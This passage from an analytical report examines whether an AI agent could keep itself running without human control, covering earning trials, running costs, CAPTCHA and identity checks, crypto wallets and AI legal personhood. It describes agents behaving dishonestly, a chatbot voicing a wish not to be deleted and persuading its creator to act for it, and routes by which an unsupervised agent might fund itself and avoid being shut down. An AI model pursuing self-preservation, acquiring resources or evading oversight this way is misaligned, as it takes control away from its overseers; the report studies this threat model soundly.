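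An agent would also have to keep itself online month after month. With a 90% chance of getting through each month, it would have only about a 28% chance of lasting a year. However, somebody could launch many agents. If ten of them each had an independent 13% chance of completing the four stages, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 75%. A low success rate for a single agent is therefore only somewhat reassuring if agents are cheap to start.

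Multiplying the published scores therefore can't give the overall rate, so someone has to test the sequence. Air and colleagues tested a sequence from first access to a running copy, but their agents took over machines by hacking, so they never had to pay for one or keep an account in good standing.

Uuk and colleagues looked for tests of the full sequence and concluded that the gap between doing component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints "remains substantial". They gave the evidence on autonomous replication their lowest grade, "speculative", but this is less dismissive than it sounds because the grade rests on two conflicting studies. Pan and colleagues found evidence for the ability, and Black and colleagues found evidence against it. Both studies received the same marks for quality, so they cancelled out under the review's rules. The reviewers stopped searching for studies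 in August 2025, before AISI published its 60% scores.

Cyber tests suggest how quickly such a gap can narrow. In its December 2025 report, AISI wrote that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage challenges. In one simulated network, they were increasingly completing the easiest of the first three stages, but success rates on the next two remained low. By May 2026, according to AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from beginning to end. The ability to attack a network and the ability to keep paying for a rented server need not improve together. But both require continuing a long task despite setbacks, which the agents of 2023 and many of those in the Shanghai experiment failed to do.

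## Can an AI agent earn enough to pay for itself?

An agent that rents its compute needs an income, or somebody to cover its bills. In public trials up to early December 2026, several agents made sales and one AI-run shop became profitable. But apart from agents funded by admirers or token sales, there is no well-documented case of an agent that found its own paying work and covered its running costs with the earnings.

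### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues express the problem as a single inequality. Over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, an agent is self-funding if:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transactions + retries

The five costs are as follows:

- Inference is the cost of running the model, whether the agent pays a provider by the token or rents processors.
- Tools are the outside software and services that the agent pays to use, including other companies' models.
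- Hosting is the server and storage for the agent's own program and files.
- Transactions are the fees for moving money. Qu and colleagues count cryptocurrency fees, but card payments have fees too.
- Retries are the money wasted on failed attempts, such as model calls that produced nothing usable.

"Expected" revenue is an average over good and bad periods, so an agent can meet the condition and still run out of money. Suppose an agent costs $15 a day to run and has a one-in-ten chance each day of earning $150. It breaks even on average, but if it starts with $150 in reserve, it has a 35% chance of earning nothing in its first ten days and using up that reserve.

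The formula suits an agent that sells digital work. An agent running a shop also has to pay for stock, rent and wages, and most sellers have to advertise. People may do some of the work for free, which lowers an agent's costs but leaves it dependent on them.

### The OpenLife experiment

In the spring of 2026, Masumori, Doi and colleagues in Japan gave a group of agents a budget and let them try to earn more (*OpenLife*, 2026). Each model call reduced an agent's budget, and an agent with nothing left would stop running. The researchers work on artificial life, a field that tries to build systems with some of the properties of living things, and they wanted to know whether an agent could maintain itself outside a simulation.

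Of the six agents, two ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4 26B, a small model on a local machine. All of them used a modified version of OpenClaw, the open-source agent program. Their only assigned task was to keep themselves going. The first agent, which took the name sami, started on 27 March, and the published account covers about twelve weeks.

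The starting balance was $600, and no agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept the agents running with an allowance of $15 a day. The paper doesn't specify whether these sums were per agent or for the whole group, but posts by one agent, sami, suggest they were per agent. *$600 to Live* (2026) describes $600 as sami's total budget, meant to last thirty days, and *What $15 a Day Buys You* describes $15 as sami's daily limit.

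An agent first earned income independently in mid-June. Sami had collected its essays into a short book, and a stranger bought a copy for $5. That covers eight hours of a $15 daily allowance, or 80 minutes for all six agents if each received the same allowance.

Sami sold more books after the period the paper covers. It had made six sales for $30 by 2 August, half of them to one reader (samiopenlife, 2026, *What It's Like When the Third One Sells*), and eleven by 12 August (samiopenlife, *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*). At $5 each, the eleven sales come to $55 in about two months, or a little under $1 a day.

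Sami's bookkeeping was unreliable. In a post on day 58, it put its total costs at $870. Three weeks later, in samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, it put them at $2,370, because it had multiplied 79 days by a daily budget of $30. The paper's figures imply that it had spent about $1,140 (the initial $600, then $15 a day for 36 days). Both posts also mention $50 from building a bot for a client, but Masumori and colleagues describe the later book sale as the first income from outside the tasks they had assigned, so they may have arranged the bot job. An agent whose estimate of its own costs is off by a factor of two can't tell whether it is breaking even.

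People helped throughout the experiment. The researchers created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested, though they didn't direct the agents' daily work. *Week 1* (sami openlife, 2026) recounts that when a code-hosting site banned sami in its first week, one collaborator set up a replacement server and another gave the agent a cloud machine. By sami's account, the $15 a day paid only for model calls, so the full cost of keeping the agent running was higher.

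The researchers also changed the system during the run. At first the software woke sami every five minutes, and in one night the agent spent 85 cents of its $1 daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. They lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. They also added modules for memory, reflection and spotting opportunities, often because an agent had requested them.

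OpenClaw's standard prompt described the agent as a personal assistant and told it "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April, the researchers removed that instruction and the agents' habit of staying silent when idle, and described the agents as artificial life instead. (Sami's account of its first week dates a similar rewrite to its fifth day.) The agents then started many more conversations and activities unprompted. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what emerged by itself from the effect of this reframing, so OpenLife is poor evidence that ordinary agents would try to earn money to support themselves. The extra activity didn't produce an income, which suggests that a lack of effort wasn't the main problem.

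Masumori and colleagues give two explanations for the shortfall. The agents' software was not yet good enough at sustained, self-directed work, and the online world gives agents almost no way to earn. They believe that the first problem shrank as they improved the software but that the lack of ways to earn remained.

The external explanation combines two problems. Some sites shut the agents out, and the agents had trouble finding buyers on the sites that allowed them. Sami reported that one publishing platform banned it and another suspended its account. Easier access to accounts would have helped with that, but not with finding buyers. The agents' mass posting drew little response, and a marketplace meant for AI agents rejected every bid sami made.

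The researchers also noticed that a language model can be good at solving problems people give it but much worse at finding problems whose solution would help it survive. Tests of paid work and AI-run businesses show a similar difference.

### Freelance work that someone else has found

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, graphic design and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. A project counts as automated if at least two of them judge that the agent's work meets or exceeds the professional standard.

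When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. Qu and colleagues cited that figure in April 2026 as evidence of how far agents had to go. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much higher scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) These appear to be the latest published scores, and models released since would probably do better.

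These scores can be compared with costs. The median project was worth $200 and took a professional about 11.5 hours, according to Scale. The evaluators let each agent spend up to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which charges more per token. If clients paid $200 for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, and the agents spent their full budgets, the results would be:

| Model | Projects accepted | Average income per project | Maximum spending per project | Acceptance rate needed to break even |
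|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $32 | $150 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $17 | $50 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $13 | $50 | 25% |

This makes the agents look worse than they were. Actual costs were lower than the limits, which the evaluators set so that most projects would finish without reaching them. Some projects were also worth far more than $200. The Decoder puts the total value of the 240 projects at $144,000, or $600 each on average. At that price, Opus 4.8 would earn about $50 per project, roughly equal to its spending limit, and Fable 5 would earn about $95 against a limit of $150.

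Using the average price assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. That may be roughly true, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer. So by mid-2026, some agents may have been close to covering their model costs on freelance work, if someone else found the work and agreed on the price.

A real freelancer who failed at five jobs out of six would soon have trouble getting more. The projects were also unusually well defined and fairly self-contained. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, caution that because tasks in this kind of test share these traits, even a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do a whole job.

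An agent could improve its results by taking only the jobs it does well, but it would have to know which ones those are. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, and it added a second agent to criticise each draft. Even an AI judge that the researchers had calibrated against human decisions on older models accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. An agent that used such estimates to choose its jobs would take on many it would fail.

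### Shops run by AI agents

Running a shop tests whether an agent can manage money over weeks or months. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while staff from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses, handled the goods. The shop lost money in the first phase, and The Decoder reports that employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

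The second phase used newer models and added shops in New York and London. Anthropic gave the agent better tools, including payment links that let it collect money before ordering goods. It also made a second agent chief executive to put more pressure on the first to perform. The business became profitable and largely stopped having weeks with negative margins.

This business has the best results of those run by AI. But a positive margin only means that goods sold for more than they cost, and a self-funding agent also has to pay for its model. Anthropic had also given the agent a business to run, with premises and a building full of potential customers. The agent needed people to do the physical work, which can be a significant expense. For example, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines that the company could restock for a fee at an agent's request.

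Less friendly customers can ruin such a business. Journalists in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Similarly, one of the OpenLife agents used an access key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it.

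Agents make much more money in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model must pay a $2 daily fee and deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, a gain of about $41 a day. The open-weight GLM-5.3 gained about $21 a day. Either amount would more than cover OpenLife's $15 allowance.

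Model costs, which Andon Labs charts separately, would reduce those gains. A run typically produces 60 to 100 million tokens, which would cost $600 to $1,000 at the $10 per million charged for output from the hosted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The text the model reads would add to that cost. A good run might still be profitable. But the simulation supplies the customers, whose purchases depend on things like price and weather, while a real business has to attract its own.

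Andon Labs' physical shops have done worse. In April 2026, the company put a Gemini agent in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. The agent arranged the electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. By 12 May, the café had made $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of its budget, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

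Some of the café's spending was on one-time set-up. But the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. An Andon Labs employee said the agent forgot what it had already ordered because the model could take in only a limited amount of text at once. Better memory might fix that, but the café would still have to pay its baristas.

The company's San Francisco store also has human employees, managed by a Claude agent. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* that the agent fired one of them in the summer. In September, an SFGate reporter found that the store had hardly any customers and was losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

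### Agents that look for their own customers

To fund itself, an agent would have to find customers, and three trials in the second half of 2026 tested whether agents could. In July, the start-up Bottleneck Labs gave an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol a working iPhone app with 61 users, $350 and a day to grow the business. The agent made useful changes to the code but spent most of its time looking for a way to reach customers. It gained five users and earned no revenue. The title of Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* gives the loss as $447, but only about $100 of that came out of the agent's accounts. The rest was presumably the cost of running the model.

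For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs then gave seven leading models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. The agents' purchases came to $360 in total, and their inference cost about $2,800. Inference therefore cost about $400 per agent, or $133 a day, which is nearly nine times the OpenLife allowance, even though almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time.

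The most recent trial used some of the strongest models available. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December, three models each started five online businesses of their own devising. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and web hosting, but no human help. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them. They had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. All fifteen businesses lost money:

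| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

The ranking was by profit, so Astra won by spending little, including only $65 per business on advertising, even though it sold nothing. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' explanation that the model had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data. Claude's businesses brought in $698 but spent about $1,711. The business with the biggest loss, a funeral-programme service, had made two sales.

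The true losses may have been larger, because the figures probably leave out inference costs. Advertising accounts for all but $24 of Astra's average loss per business, and $24 seems too little to pay for 77 hours of a leading model's work.

However, 77 hours is a very short time to judge a business. Many sound companies lose money in their first three days, and advertising can take longer than that to pay off. The OpenLife agents had twelve weeks, but they ran on weaker models. No published trial appears to have given the best models several months and enough capital to develop a business they chose.

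### Would one narrow niche be enough?

Qu and colleagues accept that running an agent may cost more than it can earn for now. But they argue that an agent only has to make a profit in one narrow kind of work, or during some periods, and that falling costs will make this possible in more niches.

An agent could cover its costs more easily by working intermittently. An idle agent can cost very little, because its files are small and it doesn't have to call the model until it resumes work. Sami's book sales would have covered about 6% of its allowance, or roughly an hour and a half of its normal activity each day. If it had run for only that long and still sold as many books, it would have covered its model costs, but it couldn't have done much else.

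There is also one report of work that might pay enough. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and running cost would make a small profit. But the two figures come from different systems, and the developer reported the income in a social media post. The agent earned only about ten cents a post, so keeping up that income would depend on a website continuing to accept and pay for huge numbers of machine-written articles.

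Falling costs only help an agent that has some income. To break even on earnings of just under $1 a day, sami would have needed its $15 daily cost to halve four times. The agents in the Bottleneck Labs trials sold nothing, so they could have broken even only if they had cost nothing to run.

Cheaper models also help competitors and customers. If writing a report costs an agent ten cents, it costs other sellers about the same, so they can lower their prices. Some customers will ask a chatbot to write the report instead. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that profit opportunities decay, so an agent would need to keep finding new ones. Agents have so far done this badly.

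Crime is another possible source of income. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise revenue may discover that illegal activity pays better than honest work. They say that training models to respect the law reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Some agents in the second Bottleneck Labs trial behaved dishonestly and earned nothing, but the researchers cancelled the agents' bills, so the trial can't show what the agents would have earned through dishonesty otherwise.

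A person could also find the niche for the agent. If a developer handed over a business that already made money, the agent would only have to keep it running, which is closer to the second phase of Project Vend than to starting a business from nothing. This seems the most plausible way for an agent to become self-funding in the near future, though the agent would still struggle when the market changed.

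All fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' trial lost money, but a sample this small doesn't rule out an occasional profit. If each business had an independent one-in-twenty chance of making a profit, all fifteen would still fail 46% of the time. The average loss was about $183 per business, probably not counting model costs, so a determined experimenter could afford many more attempts.

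## Can an AI agent get accounts and pass identity checks?

Each of the fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' trial started with a bank account, a debit card and web hosting. An agent acting alone would have to get a bank and a web host to accept it as a customer. Some sign-up checks only confirm that the customer can receive a text message, but others verify the customer's identity, and an agent could not pass a bank's identity check by answering truthfully.

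### What different checks establish

Businesses use four main kinds of check:

- A service can send a code or link to a phone number, email address or postal address. A customer who returns the code has shown control of that number or address, but not who they are.
- A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for software. Passing it is evidence that the customer is human, but any human will do.
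- A "know your customer" check ties the account to a particular legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company. The business compares the customer's details with identity documents or official records, and may ask for a live photograph.
- A card payment shows that the customer has a valid means of payment. It is also indirect evidence of identity, because the bank that issued the card has usually checked its holder.

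Practice varies between companies and countries, but the usual combinations are roughly these:

| Account | Usual checks at sign-up |
|---|---|
| Email | A CAPTCHA, and often a code sent to a phone or a second email address |
| Social media | A confirmed email address or phone number, sometimes a CAPTCHA; identity documents mainly for age checks and disputed accounts |
| Cloud computing | A confirmed email address, often a phone number, and a valid payment card; closer review of large orders |
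| Banking | Legal name, date of birth, address and official identity number, usually with an identity document |

A cloud company therefore tends to know less about a new customer than a bank does, though the customer's card can usually be traced to a bank. Companies also watch what customers do after they sign up, and an agent can lose accounts it already has, as Sami, the OpenLife agent, did.

### Tests of being human

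AI progress threatens CAPTCHAs more directly than other checks because CAPTCHAs test a skill. *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) found that leading agents performed far below human level on puzzles that people find easy. A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a different set of puzzles, covering ten kinds of CAPTCHA, in a simulated browser. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the basic puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%. The weakest model, Qwen-Max, solved 9%.

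Opus's score fell to 79% when the researchers surrounded the puzzles with distracting material, and to 62% on harder versions of five of them. The researchers also ran a stricter test, in which a correct answer counted only if the record of clicks and drags was consistent with actually solving the puzzle. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed this comparison, Opus dropped from 88% to 24%. Gemini scored highest on the stricter test, at 45%.

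In mid-2026, a puzzle alone did little to stop the best models, but a check on behaviour still stopped most attempts. Newer models have since overtaken all eight, so scores today are probably higher. But Song and colleagues wrote their own behavioural rules and did not try to reproduce a commercial website's full bot detection, which may be stricter.

### Tests of who the customer is

However capable an AI agent is, it will fail a bank's identity check that requires a legal person if it answers truthfully. It could pass only by using someone else's identity. If that person agreed and the bank knew about the arrangement, the account would belong to that person, with the agent using it. If the person or the bank was deceived, the account would have been obtained by fraud.

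Public trials seldom test whether an AI agent can open accounts and pass identity checks. The UK institute has not published a separate score for this step, OpenLife's researchers opened accounts for their agents, and the agent that opened accounts for the Stockholm café was acting for a company. None of these results shows how often an agent not acting for a person or company could pass a bank's identity checks.

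### Wallets and bank accounts

A bank account is a bank's record of what it owes a customer. The bank decides whose instructions to follow, and it can freeze or close the account. With cryptocurrency, a shared public ledger records how much money belongs to each address. Each address has a matching private key, a long secret number, and anyone who has the key can sign a transfer. The computers that maintain the ledger check the signature, but they cannot detect whether a person or a program produced it.

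A wallet is the software or device that stores such keys. Qu and colleagues consider wallets necessary for a self-sovereign agent because whoever has the key controls the wallet, without needing a verified identity, and because nobody can disable a wallet at the network level. An agent has serious difficulty using ordinary banks because it isn't a natural person.

A developer who keeps a copy of the key to an agent's wallet can empty the wallet at any time. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which copies of an agent pay into a wallet they share with their developer, who could stop them from operating by withdrawing the money. The researchers expect shared wallets to appear before fully independent ones because developers will want a share of the income. An early self-funding agent might therefore have a wallet but still depend on its developer to leave the money there.

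Identity checks apply again when someone converts cryptocurrency into bank money through an exchange, because exchanges in the United States, the European Union and many other places must identify their customers. Some companies also hold customers' keys for them, which lets them refuse or freeze transfers much as a bank would. The issuers of the largest stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar, can freeze the tokens at a particular address, though they can't disable the wallet itself.

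An agent that could pay only in cryptocurrency would be limited to sellers that accept it, and those sellers may still require an account and a confirmed phone number. Physical goods also need a delivery address. Cryptocurrency payments are recorded on a public ledger, so investigators can often follow the money from one transfer to the next until it reaches a business that knows its customer's name.

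### Payments by authorised agents

Most online shops assume that a person presses "buy". An interviewee in American Banker's *What banks need to know about Google's AI agent protocol* compares letting an agent use a card to lending it to a friend, who might misuse it, buy the wrong thing or trigger a fraud filter. The payments industry has therefore begun building systems that let a seller recognise an agent and confirm that its user approved the purchase.

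Google announced the best known of these, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 relies on "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to do. Google's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open and secure standard for agentic payments* describes two kinds. An intent mandate records the user's instruction, such as what to look for and how much to spend, and a cart mandate records approval of a particular order. The seller and the payment firms can check a purchase against these records, which also serve as evidence if someone later disputes it.

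Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops open standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, argues that without a shared system for identity, consent and delegation, companies will build incompatible ones. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the new version also allows "Human Not Present" payments, in which an agent buys something under instructions the user approved in advance, such as limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. A companion standard, developed with Mastercard, keeps a tamper-proof log of the actions the user authorised.

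The x402 protocol, which began at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, handles payments between programs. A program requests something from a server, the server replies with a price, and the program attaches a signed payment, typically in a stablecoin. HODL FM, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that an extension to AP2 incorporates this kind of payment. By itself, an x402 payment shows that the payer controls a wallet with enough money in it. A seller that wants to know who is responsible for an agent needs evidence such as an AP2 mandate, which shows that a user authorised the purchase. The seller also needs to trust whoever vouched for the user's identity.

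An agent in a rogue deployment has no user to sign a new mandate. It might still have an old one, which would work until it expired, it reached its spending limit, or the user withdrew it.

### Agent identifiers and personhood credentials

An agent identifier would attach information to the agent instead of to a single payment. Proposals differ, but the identifier would typically name the system, the person or company running it, and somebody to contact when it causes trouble. A website could then admit only agents whose identifiers it could verify. Operators who wanted to stay anonymous would not volunteer to use identifiers, so the scheme would constrain them only if websites could tell agents without identifiers from people and turned those agents away.

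Personhood credentials address that last difficulty. A trusted issuer, perhaps a government, would confirm that an applicant is a real person and give each person only one credential. The holder could then use cryptography to prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing their name. People could still lend their credentials to agents, but an operator who wanted a thousand accounts on the same site would need roughly a thousand people to cooperate. Because the credentials hide the holder's name, they would be little help in tracing an account to the person who vouched for it.

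Qu and colleagues also suggest ways to tell people from software in sensitive settings, such as using CAPTCHAs or requiring a human to confirm an action. The CAPTCHA results suggest that human confirmation is more reliable, provided the system can verify that it came from a human.

### Do these systems help or hinder a self-sustaining agent?

Standard payment systems let any agent do more. Qu and colleagues cite AP2 and x402 as examples of how machines could start and complete payments without human involvement. Many businesses are now suspicious of customers that behave like software. If these systems led to most customers being agents, an agent that nobody was responsible for would stand out less.

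Supporters reply that agents will buy and sell anyway, and that it's better to know whom they act for. In *Principals*, an essay published by the AI company Boardy, D'Souza (2026) argues that only an agent's principal, the person or company it represents, can take responsibility for what it does. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) extend the argument to companies that agents manage. They think a legal identity would make an agent's conduct traceable, while a ban would push the activity offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure. Both have a stake in the outcome, because Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state.

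The two sides are mostly describing different agents. Mandates and identifiers make an agent easier to trace only if its user takes part in the system. An agent whose operator stays out could still benefit if businesses became used to serving software. Whether the improvement in tracing outweighs that benefit depends on whether sellers insist on evidence of a responsible person. Sellers have a commercial reason not to, because every extra check turns away some paying customers.

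### Can an agent own property or make a contract?

Qu and colleagues note that legal systems do not currently recognise AI software as an independent legal actor. An agent therefore can't own property or be a party to a contract, even if it controls a wallet that holds money. Someone else, perhaps the developer or the person who launched the agent, may have a legal claim to that money, though it could be hard to establish who.

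Under a statute that nearly every American state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract for the people or companies using them, even if no human reviewed what the systems did. Those people or companies are the parties to the contract.

A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what the AI agent on its website told a customer. D'Souza recounts that in November 2022 a man asked the agent about bereavement fares. It told him that he could book at full price and claim the discount afterwards, which was not the airline's policy. Air Canada refused to pay, and when he went to a tribunal, the airline denied responsibility for what its agent had said. The tribunal compared this argument to treating the agent as a separate legal entity, called it "remarkable" and ordered the airline to pay.

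If no person or company were legally responsible for an agent, a host it failed to pay would have no one to sue. The agent would also have no legal remedy if a host took its money and supplied nothing. This matters less for small purchases, because most online sales never reach a court, and a host paid in advance has little reason to ask whether its contract is enforceable. Larger commitments, such as leases, loans and long-term supply agreements, usually need a legal person on each side.

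Qu and colleagues consider giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal personality so that victims could sue the agent and courts could fine it or require it to carry insurance. They don't suggest that this would imply human-like rights. They also warn that full personhood could let people shift the blame for harm onto software.

### Companies that agents manage

A company is a legal person, so an agent in charge of one could own property and sign contracts through it. Nay argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that the laws of several American states don't clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. This reading of company law is contested. A registered company would still have to pass a bank's checks, and banks generally ask which people own and control a company before they open an account for it.

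Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered, is considering a draft bill from June 2026 that would explicitly allow an AI agent to manage a company day to day. The company would be a new type of entity called an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which could own property, take on debts, and sue or be sued in its own name. "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company," the bill's principal drafter told Spotlight Delaware. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, published by The Innovation Attorney, says that a contract the agent signed would bind the company only if the agent's compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority.

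People would still be closely involved. Each AIC would have a single owner, or "member", responsible for keeping enough capital in it. The member would have to pay the AIC's debts only if the member failed in that duty or used the company for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. AICs could operate only in a supervised 30-month trial, and they could not do banking. They would have to log their activities and tell the businesses they dealt with that they were part of a test.

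The draft text, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), sets further conditions for anyone applying to run an AIC. The applicant must be an existing Delaware organisation. It must name a person as its point of contact, disclose any criminal convictions of its key staff and make its records available for audit. It must also swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the agent.

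Neither an agent that had left its operators' control nor a fully self-sovereign agent could truthfully meet these conditions. The bill would mainly help agents with a willing sponsor, and it would make that sponsor easier to find. The public might learn less than the regulators, however. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that the bill would exempt many of the records from the state's freedom of information law. On 19 November 2026, the bill was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the legislature.

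Argentina's government has sent its congress a bill to create "non-human corporations", which AI agents or robots could run without human shareholders. But even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. In La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026), a senator objects that nobody would answer for harm such companies caused. The bill was still before a Senate committee in August.

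Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that an owner could weaken capital requirements by dividing one business among many AI entities, which cost almost nothing to create, and leaving each with little money to lose (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). The Delaware draft would limit this during the trial by requiring a separate application for each use it tests, but a permanent law with automatic registration might not.

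### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that the Idaho and Utah laws bar government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Tennessee followed in April 2026. Its law excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines of any type from the state code's definition of "person", according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy.

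Other states may join them. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, and Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri had bills pending in June. In September, a Kentucky representative announced a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

The Regulatory Review essay criticises such laws as premature and too categorical, since research on AI cognition continues. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues instead that personhood for today's leading AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous", and recommends keeping natural persons in control and requiring registration.

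The statutes probably have little effect on whether an AI system could sustain itself without hacking. An AIC would be a legal person because it is a company, whether or not its manager is also a legal person, so excluding software from the definition of "person" doesn't obviously prevent an arrangement like Delaware's. An agent could also use a wallet in Idaho just as it could elsewhere. Without personhood, an agent mainly loses the ability to meet a bank's requirements in its own name and to enforce its agreements, and a willing person or company could do both for it.

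## Would people help an AI system keep running?

A person can give an AI agent almost anything it lacks, including money, an account in their own name, or a restart after a crash. If that person knows what they are helping, the agent doesn't have to deceive them. Some people build agents that are meant to run without them, some do paid work for agents, and some become so attached to a model that they campaign to keep it.

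### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social media site X, became known in 2024 as the first AI millionaire. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, built it from an open-weight Llama model. He trained it further on conversations with a modified version of Claude, according to *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview by the Collective Intelligence Project.

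The bot had a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came across it that summer. The Information reports that he joked with it and then gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, apparently to help fund Ayrey's project. His posts drew attention to the bot, and somebody created a memecoin in its honour called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. Memecoins are cryptocurrencies based on jokes, and people buy them mainly for fun or in the hope of selling them for more. The bot immediately began promoting the coin without Ayrey prompting it. By 22 October, the total supply of GOAT was worth about $300 million, according to *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). The bot's own share was worth over $1 million.

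Accounts differ on how much of this the bot did itself. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) states that the bot issued the coin. But Horowitz and Andreessen credit an anonymous developer, and Hu and Rong's paper with Liu, *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), attributes the coin to fans. The bot probably inspired and advertised the coin without creating it.

Ayrey told CIP that he selects among the branches of text the model produces and steers it towards the most novel ones. The posts therefore partly reflect his choices and don't show what the model would do if left alone. According to *Truth Terminal*, an entry in the cryptocurrency encyclopedia IQ.wiki, existing law treated the bot's holdings as Ayrey's personal property. He later set up a foundation to manage the bot's wallets and make decisions about its future.

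The model also influenced Ayrey, who said it had persuaded him, by being funny and memorable, "to take actions on its behalf". When he first ran it, it told him that it didn't want to be deleted and that it felt sad when he turned it off. Ayrey, who had trained the model on his own chats, did not treat this as proof of an inner life and warned that people who think such systems have a soul are "speaking to a mirror of sorts".

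Truth Terminal is good evidence that people will give money and time to an AI system that entertains them. But we can't learn much from it about whether an agent could look after itself, because Ayrey was involved throughout.

### Spore.fun

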